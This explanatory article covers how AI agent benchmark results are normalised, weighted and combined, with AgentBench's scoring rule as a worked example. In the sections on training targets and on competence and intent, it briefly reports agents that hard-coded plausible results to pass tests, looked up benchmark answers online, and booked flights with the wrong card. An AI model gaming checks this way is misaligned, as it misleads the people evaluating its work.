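# Combining an AI agent's scores on different tasks into one overall number

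## What an overall agent score is made of

An overall agent score is a single number that summarises how well an AI agent did across several tests. Public leaderboards rank agents by these scores, companies consult them when choosing a system, and researchers use them to follow progress. The tests often produce results in different units, so whoever computes the score has to decide how to combine the results.

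An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal autonomously, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The agent uses tools such as a web browser, makes successive decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task. Its core is a language model. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it act: the prompts, the tools and the control code. One model can run in many scaffolds, and vice versa. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the scaffold and the model working together.

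An environment is a test setting with its own tasks and scoring. *AgentBench* (2023), an early benchmark that spans several environments, includes an operating system that the agent controls by typing commands, a database that it queries, and a knowledge graph, which is a large store of linked facts. After each attempt, a grader, usually a program, scores the result. A good grader checks the state of the environment and ignores the agent's account of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

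### What environments return

The most common score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) lists success rates for AgentBench's operating system, database and household tasks, but for the web shop it lists a reward based on the quality of the item chosen. The knowledge graph task uses F1, a measure for questions with several correct answers. F1 combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it found), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If there are six correct names and an agent gives four names, three of them correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6. For AgentBench's card game, *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports both a win rate and a final score.

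Some benchmarks give credit for partial progress. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each of 138 long tasks against a checklist written by experts, so an agent that meets six of ten criteria earns 60 per cent. Scoring the same tasks as pass or fail can give a very different result. GPT-5.2 averaged 56.5 per cent on the checklists, but its pass rate was 28.1 per cent with a pass mark of 60 per cent and at most one round of feedback.

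An agent's results also vary from one run to the next, so it can be scored on repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of about 98 per cent and a pass^3 of about 42 per cent. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one working answer is enough and pass^k where customers expect the same service every time.

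An agent's results include what it costs to run as well as how accurate it is. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and recorded the cost of each run. On one web-browsing benchmark, two systems differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $1,577 and the other $171, about a ninefold difference.

When a task has no single correct answer, a judge can compare two agents' work and pick the better one. The Elo system, devised for chess, turns many such verdicts into ratings. If agents A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so an agent with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of the time. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum. They measure strength relative to the other agents in the pool rather than the share of tasks solved.

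An agent's score also depends on who or what does the grading. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed a set of web-agent runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts were the judges, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model was the judge.

### Why a plain average needs a reason

Suppose three agents have run in three environments, with these invented results:

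| Agent | Database (tasks solved, %) | Web shop (average reward, 0 to 1) | Card game (average points, maximum 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 120 |
| B | 40 | 0.80 | 150 |
| C | 20 | 0.55 | 210 |

Averaging each row gives A 60.2, B 63.6 and C 76.9. Agent C wins, but only because card points come in hundreds. Going from the worst possible shopping to perfect shopping would raise an agent's average by only a third of a point. If each result is converted to a percentage of its maximum, the averages are A 50.0, B 56.7 and C 48.3, so B leads and C falls to last. A firm whose work is mostly database queries might weight these percentages, giving the database 60 per cent and the other two environments 20 per cent each. That produces A 54, B 50 and C 37, so each agent comes first under one of the three methods, all of which someone could defend or at least might use without noticing.

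The person who builds the number has to make several choices, and their order matters. The first is what the number should let a reader conclude. The second is a common scale, since percentages, rewards and points can't be added directly. The third is how much weight each task's score gets. AgentBench, for example, sets each environment's weight to one over the average score of a set of agents there.

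The next component after the weights is the aggregation rule, the formula or voting method that produces the overall result. An average lets C's card play make up for its poor database work. A rule that scores each agent by its worst environment does not allow this, and would tie A and B at 40 and give C 20. Counting first places would leave all three tied.

An overall score also needs a rule for missing results. If C had never run in the database environment and its average covered only the other two, skipping its worst test would raise its score from 48.3 to 62.5 and move it from last place to first. The last step is a robustness check, which tests whether the ranking stays the same under other equally reasonable choices.

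### The quantity behind the score

Statisticians call the quantity that a score is supposed to estimate its estimand, and the same results can estimate several different quantities. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two meanings of an ordinary accuracy figure. It can describe how a system does on a fixed set of questions, or how the system would do on the wider population of questions like them. The second use carries more uncertainty because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population, so two systems may differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

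Changing the estimand can also change which agent leads. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults reported in 12 software projects, and its usual score is the share that an agent fixes. Huang compared the entries with each project counted equally, however many faults came from it. A joint leader fell from 79.2 to 76.8 per cent, below an entry that went from 78.8 to 78.0. The 95 per cent intervals for the two adjusted scores overlap almost entirely, so the data do not establish either order. Still, the usual and adjusted scores measure different things, and a reader who wants an agent for an unfamiliar project may care more about the adjusted one.

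Similarly, if one agent is better at easy tasks and another at hard ones, which one has the higher average depends on the proportion of hard tasks in the benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a limit on how much this can distort the comparison. The limit grows with the distance between the benchmark's mix of difficulty and the mix the user cares about. If the gap between two agents is large enough relative to that distance, their order is the same for both mixes.

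### Ranking models and ranking systems

Leaderboards usually test model–scaffold pairs, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a single accuracy figure merges the contributions of the model and the scaffold. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show which language model is best, which is what many readers want to learn from a leaderboard.

The scaffold can account for a large share of an agent's score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected public SWE-bench entries from 2023 to 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries were within 8.8 points of each other. The entries came from different teams at different dates, so some of the range reflects effort rather than scaffold design. Li and colleagues made a more controlled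 comparison on ten scenarios. When they moved Claude 4.5 Opus from their own scaffold to Anthropic's, its score rose from 50.8 to 71.3. The same change lowered GPT-5.2's score from 57.4 to 53.5, which put Claude ahead.

Scores from small tests need more caution. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks out of 15. But another model's score changed by two tasks when it was rerun with nothing changed, so chance could explain a good part of GPT-4o's drop.

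Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far current results support each kind of ranking. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and compares lasting differences with everything else that could reorder the table. For ranking models on one benchmark it has this form:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is leftover noise. The benchmark has n tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but doesn't change S/s. Someone ranking complete systems also wants to find good matches between model and scaffold, so S moves to the numerator, along with the variance from the scaffolds' own general strength.

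On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. On Online Mind2Web, the benchmark with the lowest figure, unlimited similar tasks would raise model reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues had just two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so these estimates are imprecise. Still, it is hard to dispute that reliability is lower for models than for complete systems, since extra tasks can't show how a model would do in a scaffold that nobody tried.

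*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined whether a small subset of tasks can reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, predictions of absolute scores got worse when scaffolds changed, while predictions of rank order stayed stable. The study ranked agents together with their scaffolds, so its result fits well with the high reliability for complete systems but leaves open whether models keep their order from one scaffold to another.

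### Different uses, different formulas

Someone choosing a system to deploy wants to know how well the complete system handles their own mix of work and what it costs. The weights should follow that mix, and pass^k may suit this buyer better than an average over single attempts. Cost can be included in the formula or reported separately. Huang subtracted cost from success for four customer-service systems and found that the best choice switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini once a dollar per attempt counted for about five percentage points of success. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of agents that build games, reports score and cost separately and marks the four systems that no rival matched or beat on both. A buyer can then choose among those four by budget.

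Ranking the underlying models requires testing each one with several scaffolds and averaging its scores. Otherwise, a model may rank too high because it happens to suit the one scaffold it was tested with. Such a pairing is what a buyer most wants to find, but it is a source of error when comparing models.

Tracking progress requires a scale that stays fixed over time. Ranks and Elo ratings are poorly suited to this, because if every agent in the invented table improved equally, their ranks would not change. Whether to hold the scaffold fixed is harder to decide. A fixed scaffold makes it easier to attribute a change in scores to the models. But if the aim is to track the best possible performance at each date, evaluators should fit the set-up to each model, since a prompt that works badly for a model shows little about what the model can do. The International Network lets the balance depend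 on the purpose of the evaluation.

A score used as a training target has to meet an even higher standard, because developers will change the agent to raise it. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided optimisation, and advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not. Training on the raw average in the invented table would mainly improve the agent's card playing. Shortcuts also matter more in training. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, and training on a score that credits this would presumably encourage it.

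### Competence and intent

An average of task success measures competence, or how often the agent brings about the result that the grader checks. It does not by itself show whether the agent does what its user intends. Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers online, and a grader that looks only at the final answer would count such a run as a success. The average also doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones, since an agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so would one that failed and leaked the user's credit card details along the way. The researchers found agents in the logs of actual runs that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which an accuracy figure alone does not reveal.

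A grader can also fail a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and arranged something better for the user than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

Adding more measures helps only in part. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on consistency, on robustness to disturbances, and on how well their stated confidence predicts success. They average these three scores but treat safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent breaks set rules, as a separate hard constraint, because an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does catastrophic harm once would still average well. They don't try to measure value alignment, meaning whether an agent's aims match people's.

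## How AgentBench turns eight environments into one number

*AgentBench*, by a team led from Tsinghua University, is a good worked example because it includes both the formula for the overall score and the full table of results used to calculate it, so anyone can recompute the scores or try another rule on the same data. The 2023 version covers 27 language models, of which eight were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 19 were open models that anyone could download. All of them are long out of date, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

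### The eight environments

Three of the environments involve code, three are games and two are on the web. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Environment | What the agent does | Score | Test tasks | Average of the 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating System | Carries out requests by typing commands in a Linux terminal | Success rate | 144 | 10.8 |
| Database | Answers questions and changes records with SQL, a query language | Success rate | 300 | 13.0 |
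| Knowledge Graph | Answers questions by following links in a store of about three billion facts | F1 | 150 | 13.9 |
| Digital Card Game | Commands four fish in a battle against a simple program | Reward | 20 | 12.0 |
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | Works out the story behind a riddle by asking yes-or-no questions | Game progress | 50 | 3.5 |
| House-Holding | Does chores in a simulated home described in text | Success rate | 50 | 13.0 |
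| Web Shopping | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | Reward | 200 | 30.7 |
| Web Browsing | Picks the next click or entry on a web page | Step success rate | 177 | 11.6 |

The test set has 1,091 tasks. The ICLR 2024 conference version of the paper lists 100 Web Browsing tasks instead of 177, for a total of 1,014, and reports the same scores for the 27 models.

AgentBench calculates success rates differently across environments. The Database figure is the average of three separate success rates, for looking up, inserting and updating records, so each kind of query counts equally however many tasks it has. The card game's reward is 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate, so an agent that loses every battle can still score by inflicting damage. The damage rate is the damage the agent inflicted relative to the total health of the fish.

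In the puzzles, a host is given the full story, and the agent can ask a limited number of questions, for example 25, to uncover it. The score is the share of the story's key points the agent has reached by the end. The language model gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the 27 models under test, acts as the host and judges the guesses.

Web Shopping gives the most generous partial credit. Leaving aside a penalty for buying the wrong kind of product, the reward is

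(matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

If a customer asks for two attributes, one colour and a maximum price, an agent that buys an item within the price limit but in the wrong colour and with only one of the attributes earns (1 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Under pass-or-fail grading, it would earn 0. The high shopping average is therefore partly due to the scoring rule, and the tasks may not be much easier than the others.

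The choice of metric also affects Web Browsing's weight. AgentBench scores each step separately because even the best models completed less than 10% of whole tasks. Scoring whole tasks would have produced a much lower average, and therefore a larger weight under AgentBench's formula.

### The formula

The team rejected a plain average because typical scores differ so much between environments. Web Shopping averages 30.7, nearly nine times the 3.5 for the puzzles, and the paper's concern is that such high-scoring tasks would overshadow the rest. The remedy is to divide each score by the average for its environment before averaging:

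overall score = (1/8) × Σ (score_j / average_j)

Here score_j is the agent's score in environment j, and average_j is the mean score of the 27 models in that environment. Dividing by average_j is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, so this is reciprocal-average weighting. The 27 models are the reference pool, the agents whose results set the weights. A point counts for more in environments where the pool's average score is lower.

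An agent that matches the pool's average in every environment gets an overall score of exactly 1. The 27 overall scores average 1 by construction. An overall score of 4 means that the agent's scores are, on average over the environments, four times the pool's average. It doesn't measure the share of tasks the agent solved.

These are the published results for the eight commercial models. The third column, calculated from them, is the plain average of each model's eight environment scores.

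| Model | Overall | Plain average | Web Shopping | Web Browsing | Operating System | Database | Knowledge Graph | Card Game | Puzzles | House-Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 4.01 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 29.0 | 42.4 | 32.0 | 58.8 | 74.5 | 16.6 | 78.0 |
| claude-2 | 2.49 | 33.3 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 41.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 54.0 |
| claude | 2.44 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 25.0 | 9.7 | 22.0 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 58.0 |
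| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.32 | 29.9 | 64.1 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 25.9 | 33.7 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.71 | 23.6 | 61.7 | 26.0 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 34.9 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| claude-instant | 1.60 | 19.7 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
| chat-bison-001 | 1.39 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 19.7 | 23.0 | 16.6 | 4.4 | 18.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 1.25 | 20.0 | 56.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 16.0 |

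For gpt-4 the calculation runs:

42.4/10.8 + 32.0/13.0 + 58.8/13.9 + 74.5/12.0 + 16.6/3.5 + 78.0/13.0 + 61.1/30.7 + 29.0/11.6

= 3.93 + 2.46 + 4.23 + 6.21 + 4.74 + 6.00 + 1.99 + 2.50 = 32.06

Dividing the sum by eight gives gpt-4 an overall score of 4.01. Its third-highest raw score, in Web Shopping, contributes least to the sum, while its lowest, in the puzzles, contributes third most.

### What speaks for the rule

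The rule is simple, and the paper gives everything needed to check it by hand. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers on how fully each one documents its evaluation. AgentBench got 0.70 out of 1, partly because it states its weighting formula. This was the highest score among eight agent benchmarks, whose mean was 0.38. A single auditor did the scoring in one pass. The audit measures only disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that the formula is good.

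Reciprocal-average weighting also makes the choice of units irrelevant. If the shopping reward ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, each score and the pool's average would shrink by the same factor, so their ratio wouldn't change. The weighting makes each environment contribute the same total to the pool's overall scores. This is a reasonable reading of "no environment should overshadow the others", although equal totals don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking.

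The paper's two broadest findings hold under both AgentBench's weighted score and a plain average. gpt-4 comes first, with the best score in six of the eight environments, and every commercial model beats every open one. The best open model, codellama-34b, has an overall score of 0.96 and a plain average of 15.7, while the lowest commercial scores are 1.25 and 19.7.

### From shopping to puzzles

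The choice of rule can change the order of models with close scores. The top five commercial models rank in the same order under the plain average and AgentBench's rule, but the bottom three do not. The plain average, calculated from the published scores, puts chat-bison first of the three with 20.5, followed by text-davinci-002 with 20.0 and claude-instant with 19.7. AgentBench's rule puts claude-instant first with 1.60, followed by chat-bison with 1.39 and text-davinci-002 with 1.25.

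claude-instant leads mostly because of the puzzles, where it scored 12.6, compared with 4.4 for chat-bison and 0.5 for text-davinci-002. Divided by 3.5 and then by 8, those scores add 0.45, 0.16 and 0.02 to the three overall results. Without the puzzles, the other seven ratios average 1.41 for both text-davinci-002 and chat-bison, and 1.31 for claude-instant. Its lead over chat-bison therefore comes from an 8.2-point difference in puzzle progress, equivalent to completing about four of the 50 puzzles.

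The order of these three models under a plain average also depends on one environment. Without Web Shopping, claude-instant would lead with 15.4, ahead of the other two at 14.8. So the team was right that shopping can decide a plain average, but for these models the formula made the order depend on 50 puzzles instead of 200 shopping tasks.

AgentBench reports a comparison of the automatic puzzle host with human judges, in which the progress score can match human evaluation. On two other puzzle measures, which don't enter the overall score, the host was sometimes too lenient, especially towards open models. These results are mildly reassuring about giving the progress score so much weight, but they would be more reassuring if the model acting as host were not also one of the models being tested.

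The same effect bears on one of the paper's findings. Vicuna-13b and llama-2-13b share a base model, but vicuna-13b was trained further on people's conversations with gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Its overall score is 0.93, against 0.77 for llama-2-13b, and the paper presents this as evidence that high-quality training conversations make better agents. But vicuna-13b's lead comes from the puzzles, where it scored 8.0 and llama-2-13b scored zero. On the other seven environments, weighted the same way, llama-2-13b leads by 0.88 to 0.74. The claim about training may well be true, but this comparison gives it little support.

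### Who sets the averages

The weights depend on which models were in the pool. The team included every kind of model it could run, but the computing power it had limited the 19 open models to at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each. Many of the open models could barely do some of the tasks. Nine completed no household tasks, and 11 made no progress on any puzzle.

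Suppose instead that only the eight commercial models set the averages. These figures are again calculations from the published scores:

| Environment | Average of all 27 | Average of the 8 commercial models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating System | 10.8 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Database | 13.0 | 23.6 | 1.8 |
| Knowledge Graph | 13.9 | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| Digital Card Game | 12.0 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | 3.5 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
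| House-Holding | 13.0 | 36.3 | 2.8 |
| Web Shopping | 30.7 | 58.8 | 1.9 |
| Web Browsing | 11.6 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

All the averages rise, which lowers every overall score. They also rise by different factors, which changes the environments' relative weights. House-Holding loses almost two thirds of its weight, while Web Browsing loses about a quarter.

That is enough to reverse the order of the models in second, third and fourth place. The published order is claude-2 (2.49), claude (2.44) and gpt-3.5-turbo (2.32). With the smaller pool, it becomes gpt-3.5-turbo (1.137), claude (1.122) and claude-2 (1.074). The other five commercial models keep their ranks.

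This happens because much of claude-2 and claude's published lead over gpt-3.5-turbo comes from household tasks, where they scored 54 and 58 against its 16, and from the card game. Those environments had large weights because the open models scored so poorly on them. Without the open models, gpt-3.5-turbo's advantage in the Operating System and Database environments counts for relatively more, and so does claude-2's zero in Web Browsing.

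The three models' task scores were the same in both calculations. Their order changed because other models left the pool, a failure of what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The gaps were small. claude-2's published lead over claude is 0.05, and one extra household task is worth about 0.02, so three more successes for claude would have closed it. But the published table, which lists the scores as 2.49, 2.44 and 2.32, doesn't show that the order also depends on how many weak models the team included.

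Neither pool of models is correct. But for someone choosing between commercial models, it is hard to see why a household task's weight in the overall score should depend partly on the failures of oasst-12b, which scored zero in five environments.

### Freezing the weights

AgentBench keeps the averages of the original 27 models as fixed weights for all later models, so adding a model does not change the existing scores. The ICLR version of *AgentBench* adds two models, Anthropic's claude-3 with 3.11 and Zhipu AI's glm-4 with 2.89, and marks both as evaluated after the weights were set. gpt-4's score stays at 4.01. Recalculating the averages over all 29 models would have lowered it to about 3.5, even though its answers had not changed.

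Freezing the weights also prevents a new agent from reversing the order of two agents already in the table. The original pool of agents still influences the ranking, but that influence no longer changes.

The drawback of fixed weights is that they become outdated as agents improve. They reflect how hard the tasks were for language models in 2023, including some very weak ones. claude-3's results already give some idea of the effect. It scored 27.9 in Web Shopping, compared with claude-2's 61.4, but this difference lowered its overall score by only 0.14.

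The effect is clearest at the top of the scale. An agent with 100 in every environment would get an overall score of about 10.1, and the shares of that score are very uneven:

| Environment | Points added by a score of 100 | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | 3.57 | 35% |
| Operating System | 1.16 | 11% |
| Web Browsing | 1.08 | 11% |
| Digital Card Game | 1.04 | 10% |
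| Database | 0.96 | 10% |
| House-Holding | 0.96 | 10% |
| Knowledge Graph | 0.90 | 9% |
| Web Shopping | 0.41 | 4% |

The published averages are 30.7 for Web Shopping and 3.5 for the puzzles, so one point of puzzle progress is worth about 8.8 points in Web Shopping (30.7 / 3.5). This imbalance was partly hidden among the models in the pool because none of them did well on the puzzles. Based on the same averages, the puzzles contributed only 15 per cent of gpt-4's overall score.

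The imbalance becomes clearer for agents better than gpt-4. Gpt-4 scores 4.01, about 6.1 points below the maximum, and the 50 puzzles account for almost half of that gap. An agent that matched gpt-4 elsewhere but had a perfect shopping score would gain 0.16. It could gain the same amount by improving its puzzle progress by 4.4 percentage points, equivalent to a little over two puzzles. A developer who wants a high AgentBench score would therefore do well to work on puzzles, which is probably not what anyone designing a test of general agents would have asked for.

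A low average score is a poor guide to a task's importance. The puzzles got their weight because 27 models from 2023 were bad at them. Those models may have lacked a valuable skill, but equally the scoring rule may have been strict, the instructions awkward, or the game one that few users care about. In the Database environment, for example, 53.3 per cent of attempts ended because the model broke the required answer format. Such failures lower the average and so raise the weight, even though they show little about whether a model can query a database.

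Frozen weights keep overall scores comparable only if the tasks also stay the same. According to its project page, AgentBench version 0.2 still has all eight environments, but the team adjusted some task settings after version 0.1. Anyone comparing two overall scores should therefore check that both come from the same version.

### The function-calling version

In October 2025, some of the same researchers went back to a plain average. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training agents on several environments at once and tests it on AgentBench-FC (for "function calling"), a revised version of the benchmark. The agent now acts by sending structured requests to named tools, such as one that runs a database query. In the original benchmark, it wrote its actions as text in a prescribed format.

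AgentBench-FC keeps five environments: House-Holding, Database, Knowledge Graph, Operating System and Web Shopping. It drops the card game, Web Browsing and the puzzles, which together accounted for more than half of the old maximum score. The researchers run each environment four times, take the average success rate, and average the five results with equal weights. Their best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored 94.5, 70.4, 77.0, 51.7 and 58.6, for an overall score of 70.4.

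The old objection to a plain average is much weaker for the new results. Across the eight commercial models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the environment averages range from 34.0 to 64.1. The highest is less than twice the lowest, whereas in 2023 it was nearly nine times the lowest. Web Shopping, which was expected to dominate a plain average, now has the lowest average of the five environments. One likely reason is that it now reports a success rate instead of a reward with partial credit, though the models and the interface also changed. Weighting each environment by the reciprocal of its average across these eight models ranks the models in the same order as the plain average.

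During training, the researchers do rescale each environment's learning signal, which measures how much better or worse an attempt went than expected, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without this step, the model learned the tasks at different rates, and in a test with a 14-billion-parameter model the average score fell from 65.0 to 59.4. The researchers evidently thought unequal scales mattered for training, even though they considered equal weights on success rates good enough for reporting the result.

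A model can have a higher plain average than another and still score lower in most environments. The smallest of the trained models, with 3 billion parameters, averages 60.0 after training on all five kinds of task, while Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode averages 58.2. Claude scores 8 to 11 points higher in three of the five environments, but the small model has large leads in the other two, House-Holding and Web Shopping.

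Some of the averages also mix two different measures. For a few older agents, Zhang and colleagues copied the Web Shopping score from earlier papers. Those scores are partial-credit rewards, while the other models' scores are success rates. They mark the copied scores with an asterisk but include them in the averages. One such agent, AgentLM-7B, averages 42.7 and ranks above GPT-4o, at 39.6. On the four environments where both have success rates, GPT-4o averages 42.6 and AgentLM-7B averages 37.5. AgentLM-7B would need a shopping success rate above 48.1 to stay ahead overall, and we can't tell from its reward of 63.6 whether it would reach that.

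## Putting unlike scores on a common scale

A plain average suited AgentBench-FC because almost all its results were success rates. Other collections of tests also contain game points, prediction errors and Elo ratings. Converting these to a common scale is called normalisation, and most of the usual methods have the same form:

scaled score = (score − zero point) / unit

They differ in where the two numbers come from.

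| Method | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the maximum | 0 | Highest possible score |
| AgentBench's rule | 0 | Pool's average |
| Min-max scaling | Pool's lowest score | Pool's highest score minus its lowest |
| Standard score (z-score) | Pool's average | Pool's standard deviation |
| Human-normalised score | Score of random play | Human score minus random score |
| Fixed-range Elo conversion | A chosen rating, such as 500 | A chosen range, such as 2000 |

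When an agent's overall score is the average of its scaled scores, moving an environment's zero point doesn't change the agents' ranking, because it raises or lowers every overall score by the same amount. Changing the environment's unit can change the ranking, since halving the unit doubles the value of each point scored there. The zero point can also affect the ranking if the method cuts scores off at some limit. With a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, the ranking depends on the zero points but not on the units.

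AgentBench's rule, min-max scaling and z-scores calculate the scale from the scores of the agents in the pool, so it can change whenever an agent joins or leaves. The other methods use fixed reference points, which stay the same when an agent joins but become outdated as agents improve.

### Percentages of the maximum

One method is to divide each score by the highest possible score, so 150 points out of 300 in a card game becomes 50 per cent. This assumes that equal percentages on different tasks are equal achievements, which is often false. In a quiz with four options per question, guessing earns 25 per cent on average, so an agent that scores 40 per cent has covered only a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score: (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2.

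A percentage also depends on which tasks the designers kept. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes a leaderboard, uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in the CritPt v2 benchmark. It left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71 per cent on the full set and 50 per cent on the hard subset. A second model that solves four fewer of the hard problems would trail it by 5.7 points on the full set and 10 points on the hard subset. Even in a raw percentage, then, how much each problem counts can depend on which models were used to select the tasks.

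Some tasks have no useful top score. A good player can keep scoring almost indefinitely in some arcade games, and no agent will reach the best possible prediction error, which is zero.

### Scales that move with the pool

Min-max scaling gives the worst agent in the pool 0 and the best 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) puts scores on a common scale to compare ten models that built prediction programs for four data-science competitions. One competition, about bank customers, uses AUC, which measures how well a program ranks cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The other three measure prediction error, so lower is better. Pinchuk flipped the sign of the errors so that higher was always better, then scaled the results separately for each competition and each time limit.

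The weakness of min-max scaling is that the best and worst agents alone determine the scale. In the bank competition, the best AUC with a 20-minute limit was 0.928, and one weak model got 0.813. If that was the lowest result, a model with 0.920 gets a scaled score of 0.93. If the weak model drops out and 0.920 becomes the lowest result, that scaled score falls to 0.

Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. In another competition, many models came within a few ten-thousandths of the best error, 0.05619. If the worst model there were 0.0005 behind the best, that gap would count as much as the gap between 0.813 and 0.928 in the bank competition.

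A scale that is set separately for each time limit can't show progress over time. In a competition on forecasting foot traffic, MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest error at all three limits, so its scaled score was 1 throughout, even though its error fell from 0.0668 with 4 minutes to 0.0655 with 20. Pinchuk nevertheless charts improvement with time in these units. The average in such a chart can rise because one model got worse. In the same competition, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error of 0.1075 at 20 minutes, and a result that bad widens the range and raises the other models' scaled scores. Pinchuk's count on the unscaled results is easier to trust. It found that in 23 of 40 cases, a model's result never worsened as its time increased.

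*F-Eval* (2024), a test of 13 language models, uses the second-highest and second-lowest scores as its reference points, so that one extreme model distorts the scale less. Two extreme models could still distort it. The test also compresses the results into a range from 10 to 90, which leaves room for later models.

A z-score measures how far an agent is from the pool's average, in standard deviations:

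z = (score − pool average) / pool standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. *ScoringBench* (2026), which tests models that make predictions from tables, computes z-scores within each dataset, reverses their sign where lower is better, and averages them. The method is useful when a scale has no natural minimum or maximum. The website *llm benchmarks* uses it to combine the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale comes from a statistical model, with three other published results. It shifts and rescales the index so that its average and standard deviation match those of the others. If the index averaged 150 with a standard deviation of 10, and the others averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 8, a score of 160 would become 58.

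Combining z-scores treats one standard deviation as an equally large achievement on every task. On tasks where agents' scores barely differ, most of the spread may be due to chance, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the chance differences.

The three invented agents from the first section show how adding an agent can change the order under both methods. On the database, the web shop and the card game, A scores 60, 50 and 40 percent of the maximum, B scores 40, 80 and 50, and C scores 20, 55 and 70. A weak agent, D, then joins with scores of 20, 10 and 10.

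| Agent | Average percentage | Min-max without D | Min-max with D | Z-score without D | Z-score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| B | 56.7 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| C | 48.3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| D | 13.3 | – | 0.00 | – | −1.32 |

C is ahead of A on both scales until D is added, and then A is ahead. Under min-max scaling, A's 40-point lead over C in the database becomes 1 with or without D, because D doesn't widen the range there. But D doubles the range in the card game from 30 points to 60, so C's 30-point lead shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

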